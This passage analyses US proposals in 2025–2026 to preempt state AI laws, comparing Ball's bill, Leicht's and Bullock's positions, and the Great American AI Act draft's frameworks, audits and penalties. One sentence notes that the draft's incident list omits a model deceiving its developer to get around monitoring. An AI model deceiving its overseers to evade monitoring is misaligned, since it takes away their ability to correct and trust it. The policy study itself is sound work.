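Colorado's original 2024 act is a good test of Ball's definition of a developer because it covered both employers that use hiring software and the companies that make it. A Denver employer that buys software to rank applicants is not a developer under that definition, so Colorado could still have required it to assess the software, notify applicants and offer an appeal. Whether the software company is a developer depends on how it built the product. If it trained its own ranking model or fine-tuned another company's, it is a developer, and Colorado's duty of reasonable care against discrimination would probably count as a forbidden rule on training and evaluation. If it only sends résumés to a general-purpose model that another company runs, it has trained nothing and the duty would still apply.

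Under SB 189, Colorado's replacement law, the rejected applicant would still receive her notice and could still ask for a human to reconsider. SB 189 also requires the software company to give the employer technical documentation, which Ball's bill might block as a disclosure mandate. If it did, the employer would have to explain the software's part in the decision using whatever information the company chose to supply.

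The proposal would therefore preempt much less state consumer AI law than Ball's list of subjects suggests. One reader of Hyperdimensional asked why anyone would want to protect algorithmic pricing, and whether states could still regulate the businesses that use it. Under the text, a state could still ban supermarkets from charging each shopper a different price, but it could not tell the developer how to train the pricing model.

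Ball's own example is that a state may regulate how mental health professionals use AI. A state could still bar therapists from letting software make a diagnosis, but it could not require developers to train chatbots to refuse to act as therapists. A ban on offering an AI therapist to the public is harder to classify, because the same company may build the model and run the service. A court could read the ban as a rule on deployment, which the bill protects, or as a rule on release, which the bill blocks.

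The bill's exemption for laws of general applicability would not cover any of these rules, because they all single out AI. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, experts agree on little about what "general applicability" means except that such laws do not single out AI.

State frontier transparency laws would fare worse than consumer laws under Ball's proposal. His definition of disclosure mandates includes requirements to disclose the "capabilities of, limitations of, or safety or impact assessments for" an AI system. SB 53's requirement to publish transparency reports, which include summaries of risk assessments, fits that definition almost exactly. It also applies to developers and concerns evaluation and release.

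Ball seems to have intended this. In what appears to be his reply to a comment under his post, he defends preempting state transparency mandates, arguing that conflicting mandates would be a nuisance and badly designed ones can become prescriptive regulation in disguise. He adds that a federal law traditionally preempts state laws on the same topic "by default". This overstates the tradition, since many federal laws set only minimum standards that states may exceed.

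If SB 53 fell, the federal replacement would be stronger in places and weaker in more of them.

| | SB 53 | Ball's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million | Spent at least $1 billion on frontier research in 36 months |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
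| Criteria for stopping training | Not required | Required in the framework |
| Report on each new model | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Developer sets it in its framework |
| Theft of unreleased weights | Counts as an incident only if someone is hurt | Always counts as an incident |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Not expressly |
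| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, since it is not a disclosure mandate in Ball's sense.

It is unclear whether the bill would suspend laws already in force, because "new" can be read two ways. If an obligation is new only when a state creates it after Congress acts, the bill would block later laws but leave SB 53 in place. If an obligation is new whenever it goes beyond what general law already required, the ban on enforcement would cover SB 53 too. Ball's post supports the narrower reading, because it describes laws that states may not enact. The bill's opening findings favor the broader one, because they criticize an existing patchwork of state rules.

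On the narrower reading, if Congress had passed the bill in November 2025, it would have left California's disclosure rules standing and kept New York and Illinois from adopting theirs. Even then, a developer could have argued that SB 53's duties were new because they did not begin until January 2026. On the wider reading, no frontier disclosure law would have been enforceable anywhere in the country for up to 180 days, because the restriction on states would have started the day the act became law, while developers would have had 180 days to publish their first frameworks.

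The list of subjects also omits catastrophic risk. A state could not make a developer publish its safety tests, but nothing in the restriction would expressly stop a state from requiring the tests or forbidding the release of a model that failed them. Such rules are much more burdensome than disclosure, and Ball opposes them. Developers would no doubt argue from the findings, which reject prescriptive regulation, that Congress had impliedly ruled such laws out, and a court might agree. The restriction could also preempt only part of Illinois's audit law, so that developers would still have to hire an auditor but not publish a summary of the results.

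### Leicht's case for accepting broad preemption

Leicht broadly endorsed Ball's proposal about a week after it appeared, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. His argument is more about power than policy. He divides the people who then dominated AI policy into "safetyists", who mainly fear catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who mainly fear that regulation will hold the technology back. He thinks both groups were about to lose control of AI policy.

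Leicht argues that as AI enters ordinary life, people worry about their jobs and their children, and politicians write bills about those concerns. He thinks this pressure mostly does not help safety advocates, who tend to assume that any public pressure for regulation does. His reason is that many popular child-safety measures would do nothing about bioweapons or loss of control, and a legislator who cares about children has no reason to choose a version that also covers frontier risk.

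On this view, safety advocates drew the wrong lesson from the defeat of the 2025 moratorium. Child-safety groups and unions readily joined them in opposing a ban that threatened the laws each group cared about most, but persuading those allies to work on frontier testing would be much harder.

Leicht argues against the advocates staying in the coalition to try to add a frontier clause to somebody else's popular bill, because negotiators cut clauses that nobody powerful will defend. The super PAC Leading the Future might be unable to defeat a child-safety bill, but it could probably get an obscure clause about model testing removed. It could also warn congressional offices away from safety groups, and advocates with less money could not promise to protect every legislator who ignored the warning.

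He also argued against waiting for a friendlier Congress. The next one would take office in January 2027, after more than a year of AI progress and a campaign season that would make AI more partisan, and no party-line bill would pass the Senate. Accelerationists also had reason to hurry because public opinion was moving against them. He therefore thought both camps should settle while they still could. Accelerationists would get preemption that went beyond frontier safety, and safetyists would get narrow but strong frontier rules.

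Leicht thought Ball offered safety advocates too little. Ball's framework duty largely copied SB 53, which they already had and did not expect to lose, so it gave them little reason to break with their allies. Leicht suggested, as a minimum, either "fairly hands-off pre-deployment testing" or light entity-based regulation. Testing would let someone outside the company examine a model before the public could use it. Entity-based regulation applies to a company as a whole, for example because of its research spending, and can cover its internal practices as well as the models it sells. Ball's bill already has a trigger of this kind, so the open question was how much the government could then demand of the company.

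In return, safetyists would have to keep consumer protections out of the bill, because every addition would make the deal less attractive to the other side. Leicht also advised them to negotiate privately at first. If the talks became public and the deal then collapsed, they would have damaged their alliances without gaining anything.

The two camps would be trading away protections that mattered most to people outside the negotiations. Leicht expected some of those people to notice, and suggested winning over a legislator or two and moving child safety into separate federal bills. He never listed the state laws that would be preempted. Alvarez criticized the 2025 moratorium for definitions broad enough to cover almost anything, and a deal whose scope was still unsettled is open to the same objection.

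In *Seductive Salience*, an April 2026 essay, Leicht addresses the worry that it is undemocratic to legislate on frontier AI without a mass campaign. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution during their term and let voters judge it afterwards, and that frontier rules need a precision that a heated public fight would destroy. This is a fair defense of technical legislation, but it is less convincing for preemption, which would override laws that state voters' own representatives have already passed. A sunset clause like Ball's would make the override temporary.

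### Leicht's forecast and the events of 2026

As Leicht predicted, voters' anger about AI centered on data centers and jobs by the midterms, and catastrophic risk was a much smaller concern. His forecast that this would push frontier safety aside has been much less accurate.

In the first attempt at preemption after his essay, nobody put a good trade before Congress for safety advocates to accept. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and the super PAC Leading the Future spent $10 million on a campaign for it. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*, written during that campaign, noted that the super PAC now talked about a federal framework but had proposed no language for one. The effort collapsed in early December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it, according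 to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

State frontier laws then got stronger. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month. Leicht had predicted the signing, reasoning that Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores, the act's co-author, had turned the bill into a symbol of resistance to big tech. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its audit requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ball's restriction would have covered much of this. If Congress had enacted it in late 2025, Illinois could not have made developers publish audit summaries before late 2028.

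Washington also changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes a source from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Mythos was a warning shot that moved the White House within weeks, although Leicht had written that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice" to win frontier policy.

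Some of his reasoning still holds. The people who reacted to Mythos were officials worried about national security, which fits his claim that public anger over jobs does not lead to frontier rules. The reaction also produced no statute. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened in the model's deployment without specific legal authority or a fixed threshold, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. If Congress had passed the pre-deployment testing that Leicht wanted in 2025, the government would have had a legal procedure for Mythos instead of relying on a request. That is the best argument for his deal in hindsight, and it applies much less to Ball's version, which did not require anyone outside the company to test a model.

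The offers in Congress improved for safety advocates who had waited. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would preempt some state laws for three years, the same period as Ball's bill. In exchange, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft adds incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification organizations, which are licensed outside bodies that assess developers' risk controls. In July its sponsors narrowed the preemption and turned the frontier part into a separate bill with independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An advocate who had accepted Ball's terms the previous autumn would have got fewer safeguards and had a harder time asking for more.

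The industry, meanwhile, had less to gain from a trade. Colorado's 2024 act was the standard example of a burdensome consumer law. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Colorado then replaced the act, which gave businesses much of the relief they wanted there without any concession on frontier safety in Congress.

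Leicht's worry that other interests would crowd the negotiations has held up better. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the June draft. Bullock, who works on AI law at LawAI and wants Congress to act on frontier risk, judged the draft's frontier framework the best yet proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, Alan Butler's privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. A quiet settlement between safetyists and accelerationists would have had to overcome all this opposition and also win Democratic votes in the Senate, a number LawAI put at seven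 in late 2025.

### Where Leicht and Ball have moved since

In October, Leicht had urged safety advocates not to bet on the next Congress, but by the start of the year he had already changed his timetable. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected deadlock and litigation until the midterms, then a short window for legislation in early 2027 that would close once the presidential primaries began. He now thought Democrats could get anything in the next Congress that they could get in this one, and on better terms. He also correctly predicted that Bores would lose his primary and that the defeat would settle little.

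His advice changed with the timetable. In the autumn he wanted to keep frontier rules apart from popular causes. In January he wrote that isolated frontier policy "is rarely effective" and that advocates should tie it to subjects voters care about. For example, they could answer worries about chatbots and children with tests for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user). He still recommended deep, narrow regulation in exchange for broader preemption, but now mainly to accelerationists. By August, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he expected both parties to enter 2027 convinced that they could not face another election having done nothing.

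Democrats won the midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects members who want heavy regulation to face a president who can veto it. Leicht had guessed that Trump would sign whatever Congress agreed on, since vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice President JD Vance's presidential hopes. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so Leicht's warning that frontier policy would be harder to pass after the midterms is still untested.

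Ball has moved further. He criticized the White House's handling of Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In a Lawfare interview, he discussed a voluntary scheme he had proposed with a Lawfare colleague for testing models through CAISI. His 2025 bill would have let the Commerce Department publish voluntary guidance on evaluations and recognize outside evaluators, but did not provide for the government to test models itself. The new scheme comes close to the light pre-deployment testing Leicht had asked for, except that companies could decline it.

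In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier policy. The show notes for Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describe him as "bullish on the states as laboratories" and pleased by the converging transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois. On its most natural reading, his bill would have blocked or frozen those provisions. He also stressed that AI companies will increasingly make their most consequential decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by deployment do not yet apply. His bill had already addressed this by tying the safety framework to research spending. He still sees a patchwork problem in laws such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services, though his 2025 text probably would not have preempted that ban.

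## The proposal to match preemption to federal rules

Ball and Leicht would both have let Congress override state laws on one subject in return for federal rules on another. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argued for a stricter approach in *AI Federalism* (2025), published that November while House Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. He wanted matched preemption, in which Congress would first decide how to regulate AI and then override only state laws on roughly the same subjects.

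### Bullock's four recommendations

Bullock does not want states to run AI policy. He thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development, which is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He objects to dividing up the power early, because a technology's problems appear over decades and nobody can tell in advance which of them states will handle better than Washington. He makes four recommendations:

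- The scope of preemption should correspond to the scope of the federal policy that comes with it.
- Preemption should cover fairly narrow categories of state law that Congress already understands.
- If Congress overrides state rules and puts nothing in their place, it should do so because it has decided that nobody should regulate that area.
- Preemption should leave Congress and the states able to keep adjusting who regulates what.

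Under the proposal, preemption need not match federal rules exactly. Bullock accepts that a comprehensive federal regime could justify broader preemption than a single reporting rule would. For example, federal frontier safety policies might justify overriding state laws meant to make frontier development safer, but not state laws on self-driving cars.

The recommendation about deregulation is a reply to supporters of the 2025 moratorium, most of whom wanted to stop the states immediately and write a federal framework later. Bullock thinks this would have made the framework less likely, since Congress would have had less reason to bargain over one. It would also have stopped everyone from learning which state rules worked.

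He also wants preemption to be short. He thought even the three years in Ball's bill might be too long, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote. He suggested two years for narrowly defined categories.

Bullock praised Ball's bill for identifying the state laws it would override more precisely than any other public proposal, but he thought its "mental health" category was much too broad. Ball probably meant laws on AI therapy, but the wording would also have blocked harmless state laws on local problems. Bullock wrote that the bill "strikes approximately the correct balance" between overregulation by states and premature preemption, though he declined to say whether the trade itself was good policy.

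Bullock's view of Ball's proposal was generous by his own standard that preemption should match federal rules. Ball's federal rules were about transparency, but only one of the four categories of state law he would have preempted, disclosure mandates, was also about transparency. Congress would have overridden some state rules on pricing and discrimination without adopting any of its own. The proposal's precise categories and three-year limit reduce the harm from this mismatch, which may be why Bullock was lenient about it.

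### Airlines, electricity and nuclear power

Bullock's evidence is mostly historical. Before 1978 a federal board controlled airlines' prices, routes and services. The Airline Deregulation Act ended most of that control and barred the states from setting their own rules on the same three subjects. The states kept their laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning, pilots' licenses and driving airplanes on public highways. Because both levels of government had regulated airlines for decades, Congress knew which rules it was removing.

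This narrow clause preempted much more than the list suggests. It covers any state law "related to" a price, route or service, and the Supreme Court has read those words broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023). In *Morales* the Court stopped states from using their general consumer-protection laws against allegedly deceptive fare advertising. In *Wolens* it held that members of American Airlines' frequent-flyer program could not sue under Illinois's consumer-fraud act over changes to the program's terms, though they could sue for breach of contract. Thirty-eight state attorneys general asked Congress in 2022 to let them enforce consumer-protection law against airlines.

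The same could happen to a matched AI law. If Congress preempted state laws "related to" frontier transparency and a developer then lied to the public about its safety tests, the developer could argue that the statute blocked a state fraud suit. To prevent this, the statute would need an explicit exemption for generally applicable laws. Narrower wording would not remove every dispute, because courts also look at what a state law does. As Bullock has since pointed out, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing.

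Electricity is a better example of a division that changed over time. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not change the price a local generator charged a Massachusetts company for power, because the transaction was national in character. No federal agency had authority over such sales either. Congress filled the gap in 1935 with what is now the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal commission control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left the states in charge of retail sales to homes and businesses.

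The division between federal and state authority has since shifted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025). In 2005 Congress let the federal commission approve some transmission lines when a state had not acted. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that this power did not cover lines a state had rejected, and in 2021 Congress amended the law to include them. Even the split between wholesale and retail regulation is now closer to shared authority, according to *Powerful Friends*, an article in the Columbia Law Review.

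The 1935 example supports Bullock's recommendation to leave room for adjustment. It is weaker support for preempting state law at the right moment, because Congress was mostly taking over regulation that the Court had already barred the states from doing. Congress also acted about half a century after the first homes were electrified.

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, because the risks are extreme and the federal government had most of the experts. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as overriding state laws that regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants or that are motivated by concern about radiation. Many other state laws on nuclear plants survived. In return, the federal government took on extensive oversight, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing commercial plants and keeping two inspectors at each one.

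Federal law also pairs broad preemption with detailed rules for medical devices, barring states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones. Bullock reports that he has never found preemption nearly as broad as the 2025 moratorium without an extensive accompanying federal scheme. Airline deregulation, by contrast, paired light federal rules with preemption of a short list of subjects. An AI developer asking for light federal rules and broad preemption therefore has little precedent.

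### When Congress has usually acted

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published two months earlier by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reached similar conclusions from a wider set of cases. It found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws for one of three reasons: to prevent conflicting rules in a national industry, to stop one outlier state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise. Congress has rarely taken over an entire policy area, and it has typically replaced the state laws with a federal rule.

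They also say the best time to act is after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before any is deeply entrenched. At that point an industry fears additional state rules more than a single federal one, so it will accept regulation it would have fought earlier. Car makers opposed California's emissions limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits too. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, with a waiver for California alone. Food manufacturers similarly lobbied for national nutrition labels once many states were considering their own. Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them but not change them.

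OpenAI's change of position fits this account, since it accepted binding federal rules only after states had begun to enact frontier safety laws.

Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in 2025 that it was too early for general AI preemption. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states, for example, had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law. Fu and Phillips-Robins saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development, and thought transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection were sensible places to begin.

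The best time for preemption differs by subject. State frontier safety laws have multiplied, but they barely conflict. Laws on companion chatbots are closer to a real conflict. States had enacted 14 new ones in 2026 by July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, but Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. This difference is a reason for a federal chatbot law, but it has no bearing on whether Congress should override state rules on hiring software.

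### What a matched law would do to SB 53

Bullock uses California's SB 53 as an example. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and protected their whistleblowers, it could preempt the transparency duties in section 2 of SB 53 and the whistleblower protections in section 4. Section 3, a plan for a public computing cluster, would remain because SB 53's provisions are severable, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. The preemption would not affect Colorado's SB 189 or any state discrimination law.

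Section 2 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. If the federal law did not mention incidents, a close match would override California's publication duties but leave its 15-day reporting deadline in force. Illinois's audit requirement would also stay in force unless Congress required audits. A looser match, covering all state laws meant to make frontier development safer, would override both the deadline and the audit requirement. Much of the fight over a matched law would therefore be about how broadly to define its subject.

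The rule limits what Congress may override but does not require an adequate replacement. Andreessen Horowitz's proposed "AI model facts" label is a transparency rule. If Congress enacted the label and preempted only state transparency laws, the federal and state laws would match in subject, but the public would still lose most of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's terms address this by also setting a minimum strength for the federal law. Someone who cares about frontier risk would need both the match in subject and the minimum strength.

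The consumer-law trade fails the matching test more plainly. Congress would regulate bioweapon risk and the theft of model weights while overriding state rules on hiring, lending and prices. Nothing in the federal law would replace the notice that the rejected applicant in Denver stands to lose. Preempting SB 189 could still be consistent with Bullock's recommendations if Congress wrote its own rule on automated hiring decisions, or studied the subject and concluded that civil-rights law is enough. In the consumer-law trade it would do neither, because the frontier rules are included to win votes and provide no evidence about whether Colorado's notice does any good.

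There may also be a constitutional problem. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there. Frontier safety rules would not obviously meet that requirement in the fields of hiring or pricing. The airline act suggests that a deregulatory scheme can meet it, so careful drafting could probably avoid the problem.

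Supporters of a consumer-law trade can reply that Congress often combines unrelated provisions, and that perhaps neither half would pass alone. That may be true, and Bullock's recommendations are mainly about how to divide power well. But by July 2026 he thought the matched version also made political sense. He called one-to-one preemption of state frontier laws a "very reasonable compromise" and predicted that a bill clearly limited to it would win over most AI safety advocates and several other opponents.

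### The case for broad preemption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case for broad preemption in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (September 2025). He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and labs, and state requirements for bias audits or impact assessments that apply before anyone has been harmed. States would keep their generally applicable laws and could still decide how their own police and schools use AI. Thierer was open to light federal safety rules, but an earlier article, *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), had called the details of such rules "secondary" to removing the states' powers.

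They had counted about 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, most of them in the states. Congress cannot keep up by preempting one subject at a time, because a federal bill takes months to negotiate and the states can take up several new subjects in the meantime. Bullock concedes that a polarized Congress may find piecemeal preemption harder than its twentieth-century predecessors did.

Early rules can also do harm that later preemption will not undo. Frazier and Thierer, who share Andreessen Horowitz's worry about startups, warn of "irreversible consequences". If a small firm gives up on a hiring tool because of a Colorado statute, repealing the statute three years later will not bring the firm back. Large companies that have already paid to comply will have less reason to want the rule repealed. Bullock accepts that premature rules can lock in a bad approach and that this strengthens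 the case for early preemption.

Like Ball, Thierer objects that one state's rules can change a product for the whole country. He concludes that waiting for states to experiment makes sense only if each state bears the consequences of its own experiment. Otherwise, California's legislature writes rules for Texans, who cannot vote it out. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) makes the same complaint and asks for temporary preemption while Congress writes a lasting framework.

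The most damaging objection to matched preemption is that if Congress must write a federal rule for every kind of state law it wants to override, the package may grow too large to pass. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025) recommends starting with a baseline and adding to it later, because trying to resolve everything at once could produce no law at all.

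The bill counts exaggerate the problem. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a narrower tracker of bills that would regulate private companies generally, which listed 56 bills as of July 2025, six of which had passed. Other items on the longer lists are often local. The Free State Foundation (2026), which wants a federal framework to replace state AI laws, includes a Vermont rule on labeling AI videos of political candidates and a New York limit on using AI to displace government workers. Neither regulates how developers build models. Matched preemption also works by subject, so Congress would not have to answer bills individually. One federal frontier law could displace the California, New York and Illinois statutes together, along with later state laws on the same subject.

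The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether early rules become entrenched. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad algorithmic-discrimination laws, including Colorado's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state frontier bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. But states were under federal pressure. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act, and Brennen thinks the threat of preemption may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, which fell from 39 in the first half of 2025 to 29 in the first half of 2026. A supporter of broad preemption could fairly argue that states held back partly because Washington was threatening to restrain them.

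### How far the precedents go

The strongest version of the claim about hardening is false, because state rules on car emissions and food labels did not prevent national standards. Congress can also move fast when it wants to. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. About half the states had been considering labels of their own. Some early rules do last, however. California's emissions waiver left car manufacturers with two standards.

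Temporary preemption can also become permanent. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a temporary measure in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. States that accept a three-year limit on their power should not assume that the limit will expire.

Nobody tried earlier preemption for airlines or electricity, so we cannot know from history whether it would have served them better. History also gives no reason to assume that federal control will be light. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation more than safety requires. A national regulator can hold up a whole industry, which a bad rule in one state usually cannot do.

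Speed is the hardest thing to judge from these cases, and for catastrophic risk it matters most. Congress often acted only after accidents. Fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft led it to create the federal aviation agency in 1958, and a deadly reactor accident and a partial meltdown helped persuade it to create an independent nuclear regulator. Waiting for evidence is reasonable with hiring software, because a state can correct a poor rule and people who have suffered discrimination can sue, but it is much worse with a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Congress has good reason to write frontier rules before an accident, and it can do so without preempting any state law.

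## The Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, was the first detailed proposal in Congress for a trade over frontier AI law. It would set federal safety rules for developers of the most advanced models and, for three years, bar states from regulating AI model development. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock recounts in his July article on the draft that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

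Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that somebody would govern AI in any case, and that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national framework. The preemption trade takes up part of the first of the draft's four titles, and most of the 269 pages cover other subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists scholarships, labor statistics, research security and a rule that employers disclose when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

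### What developers would have to do

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53, including its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment and follow that framework. Smaller frontier developers would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model, including the results of any risk assessments.

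The Commerce Department could set rules on the "minimum quality" of these documents. Bullock thinks this would be a real improvement on SB 53, which a company can satisfy with a document that covers every required item but gives the public little information. He cites xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in brief, general terms.

Some of the draft's definitions are broader than California's. Theft of a frontier model's weights would always count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that catastrophic risk would no longer have to come from a single incident. A model that helped with fifty cyberattacks could therefore qualify if the total damage exceeded $1 billion.

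Other definitions are narrower. The draft's list of incidents omits a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, although a developer might have to report this as a loss of control. The draft also covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A startup that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing would have no federal obligations under the draft, and California could no longer enforce SB 53's reporting requirements against it.

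Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Both deadlines match California's. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours for an ordinary incident, so the draft would weaken the rule in those states.

The draft's protection for whistleblowers is also weaker than California's. It covers employees who report violations of federal law on AI, and entitles them to reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates. It does not cover employees who report that a model has become dangerous when nobody has broken a law. Bullock considers this a serious defect, because legal development could still create serious risks. He adds that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix this.

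### Audits every six months

The draft differs most from the state laws in its audits. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, and its auditors check compliance and internal controls. An IVO would also judge whether the developer's framework and precautions were adequate.

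The standard for this judgment is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an IVO thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives. The model could pass if the IVO expects its medical uses to save more than 100. A model ten times as dangerous could also pass if its benefits were ten times as large. The draft has no method for comparing lives with benefits such as economic growth. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, and CAISI would decide whether they were good enough.

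Bullock prefers this system to Illinois's because the Illinois law has developers pay their auditors, so auditors will tend to compete for business by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. The draft would require CAISI to write conflict-of-interest rules, check that each IVO is independent of the AI industry, and revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation.

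The draft would make an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The only exception would be for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

It is unclear what would happen if an IVO found a developer's precautions inadequate. The developer would have to tell CAISI how it intended to respond, and the IVO would give its opinion of that response. Within 14 days of this report, the developer would have to tell the IVO what corrective action, "if any", it had taken. Bullock notes that a developer could hire its auditor on time, hand over its records and then perhaps do nothing meaningful about the findings. CAISI's rules are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but he doubts that courts would let an agency interpret its powers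 that broadly. Trahan's office was open to changing this too.

Under the draft, audit reports would go to CAISI and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of its findings across companies, though state attorneys general could request the full reports. The public would learn less than under Illinois's law, which requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report.

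### Penalties, money and the three-year limit

A violation could cost up to $1 million per day. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, which is 6 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in that class. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive incident reports could also sue to enforce the framework and reporting rules.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes state enforcement of the federal rules as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", so that federal inaction would not leave the law unenforced. The office compares this arrangement with the Clean Air Act, but that act lets states adopt stronger protections, while the draft would only let them enforce federal ones. A closer match is the food-label law that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe, which states enforce but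 cannot change. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop, and a weak federal settlement could presumably end it.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current budget of $15 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. One clause may cause trouble for CAISI as a regulator because it bars any government from regulating a company using information that the company gave CAISI. The sponsors probably wanted to encourage voluntary sharing, but a developer could argue that the clause also covers the reports it has to file after an audit.

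The federal rules would expire after three years, along with CAISI's authority and the restriction on states. In Ball's bill, only the restriction on states was temporary. Having all three expire together gives both sides a reason to bargain again, because developers would want to renew preemption and safety advocates would want to renew the audits. If Congress did nothing, developers would again be subject to state regulation.

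The timing favors developers in the first year. If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, large developers would have until January 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire IVOs, and both duties would lapse at the start of 2030. That leaves time for four or five audits of each company. But preemption would run for all three years, so during 2027 no law would require a large developer to have a framework, although California and New York would otherwise both require one.

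### What states would lose

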